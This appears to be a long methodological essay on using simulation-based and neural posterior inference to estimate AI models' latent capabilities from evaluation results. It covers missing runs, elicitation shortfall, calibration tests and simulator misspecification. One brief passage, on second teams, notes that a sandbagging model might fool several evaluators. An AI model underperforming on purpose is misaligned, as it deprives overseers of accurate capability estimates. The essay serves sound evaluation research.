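A gap in the table may carry information about the model. Verma, Bharti and Garg (2025) give the standard definitions in *Robust Simulation-Based Inference under Missing Data via Neural Processes*. Results are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when a power cut stops a server. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded results, as when a team skips the hard tasks after seeing the model fail the easy ones. In both cases the evaluator can ignore the reason for the gap. If the chance of a gap depends on the missing result itself, even after accounting for the recorded results, the data are missing not at random and the simulator has to include the cause.

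Crashes are common enough to matter. For eight agents, *Accelerate Bench* (2026) lists 768 scored runs and 349 that received no score because of interface failures, cancellations and other faults. A continuation or a new run filled each gap, and the rule for choosing which runs to count did not depend on scores.

Even a rule like that can introduce bias if it relies on new runs. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time, successes take five hours, failures take one hour, and a tenth of the active runs crash every hour. Only 59% of the would-be successes finish, compared with 90% of the failures, so the success rate among completed runs is 22%. Restarting crashed runs from scratch leaves it at 22%, because the new runs crash in the same pattern. Resuming them from where they stopped avoids this bias.

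*AGIBenchmark* (2026) counts running out of budget as an observed failure, which is right for measuring performance at the campaign's settings. For latent capability, though, a timeout shows only that the model needed more time than it had. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests at the default time limits, over half of the failed runs were timeouts, and the share ranged from 18% to 68% across scaffolds. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, few timeouts remained except among small models, and extra time didn't help with most of the tasks still unsolved. The simulator could draw the time each run would need and, when that time exceeds the limit, record a timeout separately from wrong answers.

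It isn't always obvious whether the model or the equipment caused a failure. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test in which language models manage a supply chain, recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero and as rule violations. Some calls failed because of a limit on requests per minute, which had nothing to do with the model's ability. In seven others, a DeepSeek model used all 12,000 tokens it was allowed on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer, so those failures were at least partly due to the model.

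Some tasks have a later part that a weak model never reaches. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), certain email tasks present a hazard only after the agent has written to someone, so an agent that never writes leaves its response to the hazard unmeasured. An evaluator also can't test the last stage of a cyberattack if the model never gets past the first. The evaluator can ignore this gap if the table includes the failure at the first stage, but if the table lists only the last stage, the gap is evidence of low ability. Evaluators may also abandon tasks that are too hard to set up. If those tasks are also the hardest to solve, the remaining ones are easier than average, and the simulator should make a task more likely to be dropped as b rises.

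When nobody knows why a run is missing, *AGIBenchmark*'s fallback is to report the result twice, counting the run once as a failure and once as a success.

### Giving a network incomplete data

Neural networks can't take an empty cell as input. *Missing data in amortized simulation-based neural posterior estimation* (Wang, Hasenauer and Schälte, 2024) compares three ways to handle missing values. The first fills each gap with a constant. The second does the same and adds a mask, which is a second list with a 1 for each value present and a 0 for each value missing. The third supplies only the available values, labelled with their positions. The mask was the most reliable on test problems that included chemical reactions, neurons and epidemics. It also suits pass/fail data, because without it a gap filled with 0 would look like a failure.

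For each training example, the program simulates a complete campaign, draws a pattern of gaps and blanks out those results. It then gives the network both the filled table and a mask marking the gaps. The loss is the same as before. If the summary network accepts sets of any size, the evaluator could leave out runs missing by chance, but should keep runs missing for a reason and label them as missing.

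The gaps in the training data have to follow a pattern similar to those in the real data. Sainsbury-Dale, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Parameter Estimation with Incomplete Data*, trained a masked network on 64 × 64 grids of spatial data with randomly scattered gaps. On new grids with scattered gaps, its typical error was 0.016, close to the 0.015 of a standard likelihood method. When the missing cells formed a single block, the network's error rose to 0.202, while the likelihood method's was 0.014. An evaluation campaign would have a similar block of missing data if a fault removed all the runs on one family of tasks.

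Their alternative repeatedly fills the gaps with simulated values and re-estimates the hidden quantities, using a network trained only on complete data. The method's error was 0.015 in both tests, and it needs no model of how the gaps arise. But it gives a single best estimate instead of a posterior, and in these tests the gaps didn't depend on the missing values. It wouldn't correct for successful runs crashing more often than failed ones.

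Verma and colleagues argue that masks can bias the posterior, and show this in a population growth model as the share of missing values rises. Their method, RISE, trains one network to fill the gaps with many plausible values and another to infer the hidden quantities from each completed dataset. With 10%, 25% and 60% of the data missing, RISE usually gave the true values more probability than a masked network did. However, they mainly measured accuracy by closeness to a posterior based on the complete data. When data are missing, a correct posterior should be wider than the complete-data one, so this measure overstates every method's error.

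Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues prove that, in theory, a mask loses no information. The bias in Verma and colleagues' tests may therefore have come largely from training on only 1,000 simulations, and evaluators can easily simulate far more campaigns. Modelling why the gaps occur seems to be the bigger problem.

Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, include the reason data are missing in the simulator. One example is a long-running heart study in which participants could die before anyone diagnosed their dementia. The researchers simulated complete life histories, removed the diagnoses that death would have hidden, and trained a network on what was left. On simulated data, it recovered the rates of dementia and death about as accurately as a network given complete records. A network trained on complete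 records did much worse when given incomplete ones. Evaluators face much the same problem when an agent runs out of budget just before finishing a task. Newer methods such as *OneFlowSBI* (2026) can infer the hidden quantities from the values that are present, but that is enough only when the evaluator can ignore the reason for the gaps.

### Why more runs can't separate θ from δ

The hidden values θ and δ affect the results only through their difference, θ − δ. If both rise by one unit, every possible table of results is as probable as before. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable, because even unlimited data can't determine their individual values.

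Call the difference η. Once η is known exactly, the posterior for θ is proportional to

p(θ) × p_δ(θ − η),

where p(θ) is the prior for capability and p_δ is the prior for the shortfall. The results have already done all they can by fixing η, and the rest of the answer comes from the priors.

Suppose the priors for θ and δ are both bell curves, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Even unlimited runs would reduce the standard deviation of θ only from 2 to 0.89. If the evaluator had assumed an average shortfall of 3 instead of 2, the estimate of θ would be 0.8 higher, even with unlimited runs. With a = 1, that would raise an estimated fully elicited success rate of 50% to 69%.

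The same problem can go unnoticed in estimates of task difficulty. If an evaluator bases these estimates on older models that were also poorly elicited, the tasks will look harder than they are.

Runs with a different set-up can help. If a better scaffold raises performance by one unit, the original shortfall was at least one unit. The evaluator still doesn't know how much shortfall remains with the better scaffold. Experiments on models whose hidden ability is known can supply evidence about that, but more runs with the same set-up can't.

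### No successes in ten runs

A simplified case shows how much the shortfall matters. Suppose a model is either capable, passing 30% of runs, or incapable, passing 2%, perhaps only because of grading errors. The prior probability that it is capable is 20%. The evaluators run it ten times and it fails every time.

In 100,000 simulated campaigns, the model is capable in 20,000, and about 565 of those have no passes. The model is incapable in the other 80,000, and about 65,366 of those have no passes. The posterior probability that the model is capable, given no passes, is therefore 565 out of 65,931, or 0.9%.

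The simulator can also include a 20% chance that elicitation fails for the whole campaign, so that a capable model scores like an incapable one. Elicitation works in 16,000 of the 20,000 campaigns with a capable model, and about 452 of these have no passes. It fails in the other 4,000, and about 3,268 of these have no passes. Of the 69,086 campaigns with no passes, 3,720 now have a capable model, so the posterior probability that the model is capable is 5.4%, about six times as high as before. If a model with no passes is capable, there is an 88% chance that elicitation failed.

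The table gives the probability that the model is capable for other numbers of failed runs and other chances of failed elicitation.

| Failed runs, with no passes | No chance of failed elicitation | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 11.1% |

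With a 20% chance of failed elicitation, the probability never falls below about 4.8%, which is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.8). The same limit applies if further runs pass at the incapable model's 2% rate. Going from ten runs to twenty barely changes the probability, whereas lowering the chance of failed elicitation from 20% to 5% cuts it by more than half.

A second team with its own scaffold would also help. If its elicitation had an independent 20% chance of failing, a long series of failures by both teams would lower the probability to about 1%. Real teams share techniques, and a sandbagging model might fool both, so the true figure would be higher.

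Conclusions drawn from successful runs depend much less on these assumptions. If two of the ten runs pass, the probability that the model is capable is 79% if elicitation cannot fail and 76% if it has a 20% chance of failing.

Missing runs therefore matter. Suppose elicitation has a 20% chance of failing, eight runs fail and two crash. If the crashes are unrelated to the results, the probability is 6.0%. *AGIBenchmark*'s fallback, which counts the missing runs first as failures and then as successes, gives a range of 5.4% to 76%.

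A well-trained network would reproduce the probability its simulator implies. After ten failures, it would give a 0.9% chance that the model is capable if its simulator left out failed elicitation, and 5.4% if its simulator included it. Each figure would match the share of capable models among that simulator's campaigns with ten failures. Both networks would therefore be calibrated on their own simulations, but this calibration wouldn't show which simulator is closer to reality.

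### Whether this simulator needs a neural network

The example doesn't need one. With a 20% chance of failed elicitation, the likelihood of ten failures from a capable model is

0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.186,

which anyone can work out on a calculator. The fuller simulator also has a likelihood that the evaluator can write down, provided the runs are independent once the hidden values are fixed. It is the product of r for every recorded pass and 1 − r for every recorded fail, multiplied by the priors for the hidden values and averaged over those that aren't of interest. Grading errors that belong to a whole task require one more average for each task. Even runs missing for a reason fit in if the rule is simple, as in the example where 41% of successes and 10% of failures crash. Ordinary MCMC sampling is then enough.

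NPE would make more sense if the simulator followed agents step by step. An agent might find a password early, save it in its notes and use it an hour later, or make a wrong assumption that ruins everything after it. The likelihood of a final failure is a sum over all the ways the run could have gone. With 50 steps and three options at each, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible paths. A standard shortcut makes the sum manageable when only a few facts about the current state matter. An agent's notes and files can make the state far too complicated for that, though the run is still straightforward to simulate.

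Human decisions about which runs to make and keep can also make the likelihood impractical. Stopping after a set number of recorded failures is no problem, because that decision depends only on results in the table. The likelihood is much harder to write when a team reads transcripts, reruns attempts that looked unlucky and drops tasks that seem broken. Arruda and colleagues built their method for this kind of problem, since the classical corrections need a likelihood for the selection process as well as for the results. The evaluator must still describe the team's habits well enough to simulate them.

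NPE could also be worth using when MCMC works but is slow, if the analysis must be repeated many times, for instance to try dozens of priors for δ. *Modeling intraindividual variability in affect (MIVA)*, which presents a model of how people's moods change, uses amortised inference for a study that required fitting the model to simulated datasets of many different sizes. Earlier work by the same psychologists had used Stan.

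A sensible first step is to check that the network gives 5.4% for the ten failures in the version that has a known likelihood. The evaluator could then add step-by-step runs and complicated selection rules one at a time, noting how much each changes the answer.

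## Tests of calibration when the simulator is right

In the ten-failures example, the evaluator can calculate the right posterior with arithmetic. Nobody can do this with a fuller simulator, but the evaluator can still test the network on simulated campaigns, because the simulator records the hidden values used to generate each one.

One test campaign shows very little about whether a network is calibrated, because a correct 95% interval should miss the true value one time in twenty, and a faulty network's interval may contain it only by being far too wide. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) therefore tests a method on many true values drawn from the prior.

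### Ranking the true value

For an evaluation campaign, simulation-based calibration would work like this:

1. Draw a latent capability from the prior, along with the other hidden values.
2. Simulate a campaign with those values.
3. Give the results to the network and draw, say, 99 capabilities from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the true capability. This count is the true value's rank, which can be anything from 0 to 99.
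5. Repeat for 2,000 campaigns and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network's posteriors are correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely. Drawing a capability from the prior and then simulating results gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing the results first and then a capability from their true posterior. The true capability is therefore a draw from the true posterior, as are the network's 99 draws if its posterior is correct. Thiele describes this as a guessing game in which the true value is mixed in with the samples and no strategy should pick it out more often than chance.

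With 2,000 campaigns, each rank should occur about 20 times, and 99% of the histogram's bars should lie between about 10 and 32. When the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, so the ranks pile up at both ends. When the posteriors are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. The most worrying pattern for evaluators is bars that rise to the right, which happens when the network underestimates capability and the true value ranks above most of the samples.

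The test works for any single number calculated from the hidden values. Capability and elicitation shortfall need separate tests, because a network can estimate the difference between them well and still estimate each one badly. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model is capable, the ranking would have many ties. It's easier to collect the campaigns where the network gives a probability of about 5% that the model is capable, and check whether about 5% of those models are.

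The method is good at finding coding mistakes. For example, when Talts and colleagues simulated data with a prior whose standard deviation was 10 and analysed them with one whose standard deviation was 1, the histogram was clearly U-shaped.

### Expected coverage

Expected coverage is how often a network's intervals contain the true value, averaged over everything the prior and simulator can produce. With several hidden values, the 95% interval becomes a region, usually the smallest one that holds 95% of the posterior. To test every level at once, the evaluator draws samples from the posterior and finds the share with a higher posterior density than the true value. The true value is inside the 95% region if this share is below 95%, inside the 80% region if it is below 80%, and so on.

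If a network's posteriors are bell curves with the right centres but half the right standard deviation, its 95% intervals will contain the true value only 67% of the time.

A network can also pass these tests without learning anything. If 20% of simulated models are capable, a network that always outputs 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the evaluator tell which models are capable. The evaluator therefore needs a second measure, such as the average log density that the network assigns to the true values in new simulations. This is the negative of the training loss, and it is higher when calibrated posteriors are more informative.

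The two measures can disagree, so passing the rank test is a poor reason to prefer one method to another. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, found such a disagreement with a simulator of a falling feather, where the task was to infer the strength of gravity and the feather's drag from its fall times. Delaunoy trained several methods on the same 10,000 simulations and ran the rank test on 1,000 new ones. The test firmly rejected NPE, because a perfect posterior would give ranks that uneven only about 3 times in 100,000. It didn't reject neural ratio estimation, for which the figure was 22 in 100. But NPE had the higher average log density, 1.55 against 0.90, so it was closer to the true posterior on average.

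### Random reference points

Ordinary coverage tests miss some biases even when the posterior is informative. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example in which the posteriors' errors have the right sizes overall, but the posterior always lies too close to the middle of the range when the true value is near either end. Coverage is still correct at every level. In an AI evaluation, a network with this bias would underestimate the capabilities of the strongest models.

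Their own test, TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), did find the bias. For each simulated dataset, it picks a random reference point among the possible hidden values and calculates the share of posterior samples that lie closer to that point than the true value does. With a correct posterior, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The test needs only samples, so it also suits diffusion models, whose densities are slow to compute.

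Lemos and colleagues prove that a posterior must be exact if it passes for every way of choosing the reference points, including ways that depend on the data. No real test can try them all, so a wrong posterior can pass. In an experiment with 500 simulated datasets, a posterior that just repeated the prior passed when the reference points were independent of the data, but failed when each was close to one of the observations. For a campaign, the evaluator could put the reference point near the ability estimated from the raw success rate.

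### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

*Averting A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured expected coverage for seven methods: NPE, neural ratio estimation, sequential versions of the posterior, likelihood and ratio methods, and two forms of ABC. The seven test problems were an artificial one and simulations of a queue, an epidemic, predators and prey, particle collisions, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The test data always came from the same simulator as the training data, so simulator mismatch couldn't explain any failure.

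The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For each amortised method and number of simulations, the researchers trained five networks and tested them on at least 5,000 new datasets. Non-amortised methods handle only one dataset at a time, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure for each of 300 datasets. Excluding the two astronomy problems, a typical non-amortised method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortised one.

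Every method gave overconfident posteriors on at least some problems. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many didn't guarantee good coverage. Sequential methods and ABC were generally more overconfident than amortised ones. This is surprising for sequential methods, which are meant to make the most of a small number of simulations. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an overconfident first round may steer later simulations away from plausible values, making each round worse than the last.

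Too few simulations can also make a network underconfident. In the steel test of Frazier and colleagues, they made the intervals much too wide. So an evaluator has to run the calibration tests, rather than assume that a hastily trained network will be overconfident or widen its intervals by a fixed amount.

Evaluators should be able to run simulations much faster than astronomers can. On one processor core, 1,000 simulations of the star streams took about 11 hours, while 1,000 simulations of the simplest problems took 0.2 seconds. A statistical simulator of pass/fail results should take much closer to 0.2 seconds per 1,000 simulations, so a million simulated campaigns might take a few minutes.

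### Making posteriors more cautious

A posterior is conservative if its credible regions contain the true value at least as often as their stated probabilities imply. Hermans and colleagues prefer posteriors that err this way, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research, which does more harm than failing to exclude an implausible one.

The simplest remedy tested is an ensemble, which averages the posteriors of several separately trained networks. Where the networks disagree, the averaged posterior is wider than a typical member's. Ensembles of five consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, though some were still overconfident. Training each member on a different random resample of the simulations didn't always help, perhaps because each was then trained on fewer distinct simulations.

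Other remedies change the training. Balancing, which Delaunoy and colleagues first developed for neural ratio estimation, penalizes a classifier when its average outputs on genuine and shuffled pairs don't add up to 1, as they would for an ideal classifier. This penalty tends to make posteriors either well calibrated or too wide. Another approach adds the coverage error to the loss. Delaunoy's thesis also treats the network's weights as uncertain, which reduced overconfidence even with few simulations but requires a Bayesian analysis of the weights.

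The most recent proposal is from May 2026. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, train the network against the worst distribution within some distance of the simulated data. The exact version is hard to compute, so in practice they minimise

L + ε × √(average of |∇ℓ|²),

where ℓ is the loss on one simulated pair, L is the average loss over all of them, and ∇ℓ measures how fast ℓ changes if the data or the hidden values shift slightly. An overfitted network puts sharp peaks of probability on its training examples, and the penalty discourages them. The setting ε controls how strongly.

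They compared four kinds of training on four standard problems with up to 16,384 simulations. Ordinary NPE was overconfident on two of the problems, even with larger budgets. Balancing was too cautious on some problems and overconfident on others when simulations were scarce. Training on coverage error was conservative on all but one problem, though it sometimes broke down numerically. The new method gave conservative or nearly exact coverage in almost every test, but was slightly overconfident on the predator–prey problem with 1,024 simulations. It also had the best log density overall. These comparisons may overstate the benefit of the remedies, because the main tests left out early stopping, a routine safeguard against overfitting.

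All these methods can reduce precision. On the predator–prey problem with 2,048 simulations, accuracy on new data was best at ε = 0.14, and larger values made the posteriors needlessly wide. Since uncertainty from random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a posterior 40% wider than necessary loses about half the information in a campaign's runs. The extra computing time is small by comparison. The new training took about 1.25 times as long as usual on a graphics processor, although choosing ε raised the total time for one problem from 93 seconds to 1,521.

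A conservative posterior can also understate danger. Suppose the best estimate of a model's capability is one unit below a danger threshold. Doubling the posterior's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability that the model is over the threshold from 2% to 16%. If the best estimate is one unit above the threshold, the same change lowers the probability from 98% to 84%. An evaluator with a fast simulator would do better to run more simulations until the posterior is accurate than to widen it on purpose.

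Thiele's 2026 review still names training on limited simulations as the critical problem for astrophysics and cosmology. Laplante and colleagues prove error bounds for their method, but the ε that would guarantee the main bound is far too conservative to use, so for now users have to choose ε by testing.

### What averages hide about rare dangers

All the coverage figures so far are averages over the prior. Suppose a network's 95% intervals contain the true capability only 50% of the time for the most capable 2% of simulated models, and 96% of the time for the rest. The average is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 96%, or about 95%. The network would pass the usual test even though its intervals miss the true capability half the time for the models that matter most.

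Even an exact posterior can behave similarly. Suppose the prior for capability is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the campaign measures capability with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The exact 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of all campaigns, but in only about 64% of those where the model is in the top 2%. In the other 36%, the whole interval is too low. The posterior is centred below a very high measurement because such measurements are usually partly luck. This adjustment is right for most models with such a measurement, but it underestimates the truly exceptional ones.

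Evaluators should therefore break down average coverage by the test campaigns' results and by true capability. A correct posterior has 95% coverage in every group of results, so a shortfall there means the network's posterior is wrong. Coverage at some true capabilities can fall below 95% even when the posterior is correct, but these figures show how often the whole procedure would understate a dangerous model's capability. More training won't fix a shortfall that occurs with a correct posterior, which takes more informative runs or a prior that gives more weight to high capability.

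Grouping test campaigns by their results can reveal a large calibration error without many campaigns. A group that holds 2% of 1,000 campaigns contains 20. If the posterior is correct, its 95% interval should contain the true value in about 19 of those 20. If it does so in only 10, chance is not a plausible explanation.

### Testing the posterior for one set of results

The evaluator needs to trust the posterior for the real campaign's results. If those results are simple, such as ten failures on one task, the evaluator can easily check the network's answer by simulating campaigns, keeping those with the same results, and counting how many involve a capable model. The check takes more simulations when matches are rare or the probability is very small. To confirm with 95% confidence that a probability is no higher than 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 matching campaigns, none with a capable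 model. If only one campaign in 10,000 matches, that requires about 30 million simulations.

A method that works well elsewhere can also fail when probabilities are low and the data contain many zeros, as in evaluations of rare capabilities. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation for mapping HIV from household surveys and found a slight bias, which they traced to areas with few positive tests. They considered it a good approximation for Kenya, where about 5% of people had HIV, but inappropriate for Australia, where 0.1% did and most samples would contain no cases.

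When exact matches are too rare, a classifier can do the comparison. Delaunoy describes a test by Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues that trains a classifier on pairs of results and hidden values. Half the pairs contain the true hidden values, and the other half contain values drawn from the network's posterior. If the posterior is right for the real results, the classifier should do no better than chance at telling the two kinds of pair apart for those results. Shuffling the labels and retraining the classifier shows how much apparent success could be due to chance. Thiele warns that local tests need more simulations than global ones and may be impractical in realistic cases. They should usually be feasible when the evaluation simulator takes little compute, though a poorly trained classifier could miss a real error.

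### Why a wrong simulator passes

None of these tests can detect simulator mismatch, because the test campaigns come from the same simulator as the training campaigns. Passing them shows only that the network correctly infers hidden values from results under the simulator's assumptions.

Talts and colleagues recommend adding posterior predictive checks, which do use the real results. The evaluator draws hidden values from the posterior, runs the simulator with them and checks whether the real campaign looks typical of the simulated ones. This could reveal, for example, that real runs time out far more often than simulated ones. But ten failures look typical whether or not the simulator allows for failed elicitation, so the check would miss the assumption that changed the answer from 0.9% to 5.4%.

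The evaluator can at least measure how much a particular mistake would matter, by training the network on one simulator and testing it on campaigns from another.

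## Experiments in which the simulator is wrong

Statisticians have run many experiments in which they train a network on one simulator and test it on data from another, both on artificial problems and in other sciences.

### What counts as a mismatch

Let p\*(x) be the real distribution of results, meaning how often each possible table of passes and fails would occur if the evaluator repeated the same campaign many times. *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) uses the standard definition, under which a simulator is misspecified if no hidden value θ makes p(x|θ) equal to p\*(x). For instance, if the simulator draws grading errors separately for each run but real errors affect whole tasks, no ability value will reproduce the real clusters of failures.

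Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, argue that this definition is too narrow for neural networks. Even if some θ fits perfectly, a network will do badly when the prior rarely produces that θ, because it was trained on few examples like the real data. They therefore compare p\*(x) with the distribution of the data that the prior and simulator together produce, and call the simulator misspecified if the two differ by more than a chosen threshold.

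The standard definition also fails to cover an error that matters more for evaluators. A simulator that leaves out the elicitation shortfall can still match the real results exactly, because the results depend only on capability minus shortfall. It then counts as well specified, even though its estimate of capability is too low by the size of the shortfall.

### Exact inference and extrapolation

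When the simulator is wrong, exact Bayesian inference still behaves predictably. As Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the posterior settles, as data accumulate, on the θ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from reality to the simulator,

∫ p\*(x) log[p\*(x) / p(x|θ)] dx.

Suppose a model has an ability of 3, half the tasks have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 3, and a = 1. In each half, a fifth of the tasks have broken graders that fail every attempt. The recorded pass rate is then 58%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the broken graders will eventually conclude that the ability is about 2.0, because the item response formula gives a 58% pass rate at that ability. Adding more tasks makes the evaluator more confident in this wrong answer. The size of the error stays stable, though, and anyone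 who finds the broken graders can calculate it.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out that a neural network's training loss does not constrain its answers to data unlike the simulations, so the network has to extrapolate. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes NPE with normalizing flows as especially vulnerable.

Both failures occur in a simple test by Cannon and colleagues. Their simulator draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, then reports the sample's mean and standard deviation. The "real" data contain extra noise, which at one setting raises the true standard deviation to 2.24. The reported standard deviation doesn't affect exact inference, because the simulator fixes the true one at 1. The resulting posterior is centred in a sensible place but too narrow,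 so its 95% intervals would contain the true mean only about 62% of the time.

The networks did much worse. In training, the reported standard deviation was almost always between 0.8 and 1.2, so 2.24 was far from the values they had been trained on. NPE and neural likelihood estimation put their probability on ranges of θ that didn't overlap. Networks retrained from different random starting points lost accuracy in a similar way, but the error of any one network was unpredictable, so there was no constant bias to subtract.

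### How badly networks fail

For their main experiments, Cannon and colleagues used three models whose exact posterior they could compute: the bell curve, a model of financial volatility, and a standard test problem with five hidden values. They generated 50 datasets from each model, distorted each dataset at four increasing levels, and kept an undistorted version for comparison. They then checked whether the networks still matched the exact posterior of the wrong simulator. This test is lenient because that posterior may itself be far from the truth.

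As the distortion increased, the networks generally became more overconfident and varied more from one training run to the next. In the volatility model, where the distortion imitated a sudden market shock, no method was satisfactory at every level of distortion. Averaging several networks helped only partly. ABC, the counting method, stayed cautious at every level on the bell curve and was only slightly overconfident at the worst level on the five-value problem.

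These distortions are fairly artificial. Schmitt and colleagues tested a case closer to an evaluation with a few bad runs. They trained a network on a model of how quickly people make simple decisions, then replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses, or a mixture. They compared the network's posteriors with those from Stan, the MCMC program, on 100 datasets of each kind. The table shows the differences as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is larger when the distributions of two sets of samples are less alike.

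| Contamination | Distance between the network's and Stan's posteriors | Distance between test data and training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

Stan used the same wrong model, so the gap between its posteriors and the network's comes from extrapolation. The same share of bad data did about five times as much damage when the responses were fast as when they were slow. Neural likelihood estimation has a similar weakness. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026), one-sided outliers making up 10% of the data substantially distorted its estimates of a distribution's spread and skew.

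But neural methods don't always fail when the simulator is wrong. Kelly and colleagues fitted a model in which each value in a series is related to the one before, with a strength θ between −1 and 1. The data came from a different process with no such relationship, so the sensible estimate of θ was zero. ABC's estimate settled at zero and NPE also did well, but neural likelihood estimation put its probability at the edge of the allowed range. The researchers say it is hard to predict which neural method will work well in these cases. A theorem describes where ABC's estimates settle when the simulator is wrong, but nobody seems to have proved one for neural methods.

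*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compared NPE with networks trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction. When both assumed the wrong kind of nonlinear curve, NPE's prediction error was 8.56 and the alternative's was 0.12. Mittal and colleagues see this as an advantage of the alternative under misspecification. However, NPE also did far worse on a one-dimensional nonlinear problem when the assumed model was right, with an error of about 15 against 0.4. Much of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of inferring the weights of a small neural network, which these problems require.

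Their tests on real tabular data support this reading. For linear regression, networks trained only on simulations had errors between 8.3 and 12.9 with NPE and between 7.5 and 11.1 with the alternative, compared with 23.5 for random draws from the prior. Both methods therefore transferred reasonably well when the posterior was simple. The alternative also needs a formula for the likelihood, which evaluators won't have for the complicated simulators that make NPE attractive.

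### Models stronger than any in the simulations

A simulator can describe individual runs perfectly and still cover too small a range of abilities. This is a risk with frontier models, because an evaluator might base the range on earlier, weaker models.

Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Don't Cut Corners*, trained networks on 3,000 simulations with two hidden values, both between −1 and 1. They then tested a case where both true values were 0.8 and the exact posterior extended beyond that range. For one value, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.30, while the network's posterior had a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If both posteriors are roughly bell curves, the exact one gives a 25% chance that the value is above 1.3, and the network's gives 0.6%. An evaluator with a danger threshold at 1.3 who relied on the network would greatly underestimate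 the chance of exceeding it. For the other value, the network's mean was also too low, but its posterior was too wide.

Networks trained partly on simulations from beyond the original range gave means between 0.94 and 1.01 for the first value. Evaluators can easily extend their own training range by simulating models much more capable than any they expect to test.

A dataset can also differ in size from those the network was trained on. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) tested networks on up to five times as many observations as in training. On all six test problems, ordinary networks were less accurate than ones with a built-in rule for how uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Tripling the training steps didn't change that ranking. A network trained on campaigns of up to 20 runs therefore shouldn't be used to analyse a campaign of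 100.

### Detecting a mismatch

Since a network's answer gives no reliable sign that it is extrapolating, Schmitt and colleagues check the data before they reach the inference network:

1. During training, an extra penalty pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard bell curve.
2. The summary network condenses the real data, and the user measures the MMD between the real summaries and the simulated ones.
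3. The user repeats the measurement with fresh simulated datasets in place of the real ones, to see how large the distance gets by chance.
4. If the real distance is larger than 95% of these, the test raises an alarm. It should therefore raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

The squared distance is

MMD² = E[κ(s, s′)] + E[κ(r, r′)] − 2E[κ(s, r)],

where s and s′ are summaries of simulated datasets, r and r′ are summaries of real ones, and κ measures how close two summaries are. The distance is large when the simulated summaries resemble one another much more than they resemble the real ones.

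In the table of reaction times, the distance between test and training data rises with the posterior error, so the distance is a useful warning there. Schmitt and colleagues also tried the method on a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. They generated data from three versions of the model, each with one part missing. Given a single time series, the test detected the problem 99.8% of the time when the missing part was the model of public-health interventions, 79% when it was the model of case reporting and 63% when it was the carrier stage. With five series, it detected all three almost every time.

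The test detected no misspecification in the real German data, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified. That seems too strong, because with a single series the test would miss an error like omitting the carrier stage 37% of the time. An evaluator with only one campaign likewise couldn't rule out such an error just because the test detected nothing.

In a test with two unknown means, a summary network with two summaries couldn't detect that the simulator's noise was wrong, but its posteriors stayed fairly accurate. A network with four summaries detected the problem but gave worse posteriors, presumably because the extra summaries passed unfamiliar information to the inference. Evaluators could avoid this trade-off by using details such as run times to check the simulator while leaving them out of the network that estimates capability.

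Posterior predictive checks are less dependable. If the posterior is wrong, so are the predictions, and a wrong simulator can still predict well. In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) simulated small epidemics and fitted five models to them. The average prediction error was 0.163 for the correct model and 0.085 for one that wrongly assumed the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected. Choosing the model with the lowest error would have selected this wrong model in 90% of trials and the correct model in none.

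Their alternative, neural evidence estimation, trains a normalizing flow on the simulated data without the hidden values. The flow estimates p(x), the probability density that the prior and simulator together assign to any dataset. The test finds the share of simulated datasets with a lower density than the real one and raises an alarm if that share is very small.

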